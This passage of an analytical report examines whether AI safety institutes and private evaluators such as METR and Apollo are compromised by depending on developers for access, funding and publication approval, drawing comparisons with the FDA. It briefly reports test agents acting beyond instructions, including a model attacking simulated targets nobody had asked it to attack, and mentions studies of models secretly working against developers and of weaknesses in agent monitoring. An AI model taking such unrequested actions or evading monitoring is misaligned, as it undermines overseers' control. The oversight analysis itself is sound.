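| Apollo works inside OpenAI | Four months |
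| AISI tests OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 | Weekly, from May to at least September |

Even these periods can leave investigators little time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. If each worked eight hours a day on site, they had less than seven minutes per transcript, so they presumably used software to sort the transcripts.

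The examples are too few to prove a pattern, but testers seem to get the least time just before a release, when a bad result could still delay it. Developers have given testers more time when they were helping to improve the developers' safeguards.

### Findings that developers would not have chosen

AISI has nevertheless criticised the companies whose cooperation it most needs. In August 2026 it reported that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had misbehaved in its tests, according to Business Standard's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. The following month it published results on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack, and did so more often than an earlier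 OpenAI model.

These reports are good evidence that dependence has not silenced AISI. Neither company is known to have withdrawn access in response. The White House interrupted AISI's testing that autumn, and testing resumed in October.

Some alarming results may suit a developer, however, because a finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises how capable it is. In April 2026, while discussing Anthropic's Mythos model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "fear-based marketing" effective, according to Transformer. Reports that a model ignored its instructions, or that testers broke its safeguards, are therefore better evidence of an institute's candour than reports of what the model can do.

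CAISI has published less about American models. In late 2024 it and AISI published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published a detailed and critical report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, which may have made criticism easier, but criticising a Chinese company also suited the US government. CAISI's recent silence may simply be because the Trump administration has blocked it from publishing its assessments.

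Researchers could test for leniency by comparing how the institutes describe similar faults in models they can download and in models they need permission to test. The comparison would have to account for real differences between the two groups. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, so harsher reports on downloadable models might be deserved.

### What outsiders cannot see

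The public can't tell from published findings what an institute left out. Suppose two institutes each test 20 models. If one finds serious faults in 5 and reports them all, while the other finds serious faults in 12 and reports only 5, the public would see 5 critical reports from each.

Drug research offers a way to detect selective publication. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's list of 74 antidepressant trials with what had appeared in journals. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 had been published. Of the other 36, 22 had not been published, and 11 had been published in a way that made the drug look effective. Turner's team could find the missing trials only because the FDA had a complete list.

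There is no public list of the tests that outsiders have run on AI models. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would keep its methods confidential to stop anyone from manipulating the tests. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Both policies are reasonable, but readers cannot tell how much is missing. A register listing each test and the date it ended could help without revealing the methods or results.

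A register would still omit tests that never took place. A tester may decide against proposing an experiment that it expects the developer to refuse, or may spend its limited days on questions the developer finds useful. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that existing tests served companies better than they served regulators or the public. The institute thought companies gave priority to performance and to risks that could hurt their reputations.

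Dependence can also affect the wording of a report. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and much confidential information. They could not veto the public report, but until they approved the use of their information, any of them could leave the project without METR disclosing it.

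METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It had been fairly slow to challenge the redactions they wanted, had avoided inviting comparisons between them, and in some cases had dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

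This is the most direct evidence that dependence on access changes how a tester behaves. The effect may have been small, since METR stood by its conclusions and a careful evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend. But readers have to trust METR's view of which claims mattered. The institutes have published no similar account, so they may have made no such concessions or may not have disclosed them.

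METR has also bluntly criticized a developer's risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR had revised its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions and explained the differences (METR 2026), so readers could see how Anthropic's response had affected the review.

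### Chemical and biological risks

Secrecy is easiest to justify when a test concerns chemical or biological weapons, because detailed results could show a would-be attacker which model to use or where its safeguards fail. But secrecy would also hide a weak test or an overly favorable interpretation of the results.

Institutes and developers tend to leave out different information. AISI's first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology among other subjects but identified the five models only by colours, so the public could learn something about the general level of risk but not which company's model had done badly. In a system card, a developer names the model and usually says whether it has crossed the developer's danger threshold. But the developer also sets that threshold, chooses most of the tests and writes the conclusion.

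The public may also learn about an institute's work from the developer whose models it tests. The public account of AISI's weekly tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards came from OpenAI, which said the testers had used non-public tools. The testing probably improved the safeguards, but OpenAI had an interest in presenting it as a success, and the public could not check how many faults remained.

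*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to share such information. Developers would give details of how they built a model only to governments. They would report its risks, including dangerous biological abilities, to governments, other developers and selected independent experts. The researchers acknowledged that the two kinds of information overlap. Their plan would let more people check a developer's claims, but the public would still have to trust those people.

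SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Outsiders therefore have the weakest publishing rights on a subject that the public is least able to check for itself. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

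Governments could check whether testers are lenient without publishing anything dangerous. A second team with security clearance could repeat a random sample of the tests, as engineering colleges did with auditors' measurements in Gujarat, and publish only how often its results matched the first team's. AISI and CAISI could do this for each other.

### Who pays the private evaluators

Private evaluators do some of the same work as the institutes, often under more direct commercial pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

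METR gets most of its money from foundations and individual donors. AISI also funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help. METR does not accept money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments, about seven times CAISI's annual funding from Congress. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, which it would otherwise have to buy. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

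Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, and pointed to its conflict-of-interest policy and publishing rules as safeguards. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, is more openly commercial. It has venture capital funding, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

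Fair pay matters. Gujarat's auditors charged too little to do all the measurements properly, and an unpaid evaluator may also cut corners. Having several clients could make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, as Pham-Kanter's study of FDA advisers suggests. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so losing one as a client could still badly hurt an evaluator's finances. Donations avoid this reliance on AI companies, but donors have their own views about AI, and an evaluator could come to depend on pleasing them.

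### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could follow a model through training and ask staff why they made particular decisions, which a test just before release does not allow.

The companies then disagreed with evaluators over publication. Sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator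 from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause can protect real secrets, but its effect depends on who decides what is confidential.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

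METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said that outside evaluators of leading models need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's present terms do not meet the last condition.

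The independence of another evaluator is in doubt. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty could still do honest work, but a harsh report might put the joint business at risk as well as the evaluation contract.

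Anthropic compared its plan to the supervision of large banks, where government examiners work inside the bank. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
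| Apollo | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions. These protections are useful because they would make gaps in the evidence visible.

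Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI called this a first phase and said it fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, which did not require employee-level access.

Staff may also be wary of speaking to evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to volunteer what they know, and evaluators would struggle to detect that.

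METR has kept publishing on both companies. In October it reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and by early November it had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. But the embedded arrangements are too recent to show what happens when an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a valuable product.

### Whether trust buys more than compulsion

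Developers may show more to testers who cannot punish them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Revealing a fault to the AI Office could lead to a fine, whereas AISI can only advise a fix. The law can force a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily make engineers explain which of their own tests they distrust.

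Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI let AISI test its biological safeguards every week for months, and METR now works beside Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help it avoid blind spots, so it has a reason to cooperate even if no law requires it to.

However, AISI relied on trust and did not get the models it wanted in early 2024, or Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Much of the new openness in 2026 came after serious incidents and growing calls for compulsory rules, so the companies were not acting on trust alone. Legal powers need not end cooperation. Drug companies must submit their trial data to the FDA, and they still ask the agency for thousands of meetings a year.

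Trust therefore seems most useful for research and for repairing safeguards, where both sides want the same thing. It is less reliable when a finding could delay a release. A law could guarantee minimum access, such as a few weeks with the final version of a model, and leave developers free to offer more. Lawmakers would have to define the minimum carefully. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

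### Influence over the rules themselves

Developers can also influence what governments decide to test and whether testing becomes compulsory. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too much.

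Fifteen of them described companies setting the agenda, thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned companies' control of information, the channel most relevant to model testing. These counts reflect what informed people worried about in 2024, not how often capture happened, so they fall well short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

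In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered the FDA as a model for requiring government approval before AI models are released, and doubted that a simple copy would work. A drug is a fixed product, and any harm it does falls mainly on the person who takes it. An AI product is hard even to define, because developers keep changing their models and other companies build on them. Some of the harms may be impossible to estimate in advance, and they could spread far beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could reduce some of these problems.

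An approval system could also lead to industry fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants British regulators to be able to block dangerous models, noted in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees or levies on industry might become necessary. Under such a system, AISI would have the legal power it lacks today, but its reviewers could come to depend on developers for money, as the FDA's reviewers depend on drug companies.

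For now, the two kinds of institution depend on industry in different ways:

| Channel | At the FDA | At an AI safety institute | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies pay for most drug review and negotiate the terms every five years | Taxes pay, but losing access to leading models would weaken the case for funding | FDA: weak, because studies can't separate the source of the money from its other effects. Institutes: no direct evidence |
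| Deadlines | The FDA agrees to goal dates, but a drug stays off the market if it misses one | The developer chooses the release date and need not wait for the tests | FDA: moderate but disputed. Institutes: good evidence that time runs short, none that this softened a finding |
| Information | Companies run the trials and meet reviewers often, but the FDA can demand more data | Developers decide which models, records and staff the testers see | FDA: suggestive, mainly from surveys and aducanumab. Institutes: strong that developers limit access, weak that findings soften, with METR the clearest case |
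| Careers | Many reviewers later join drug companies | Specialists move between developers and institutes | FDA: one dissertation with mixed results, and stronger evidence from patent examiners. Institutes: only individual moves |
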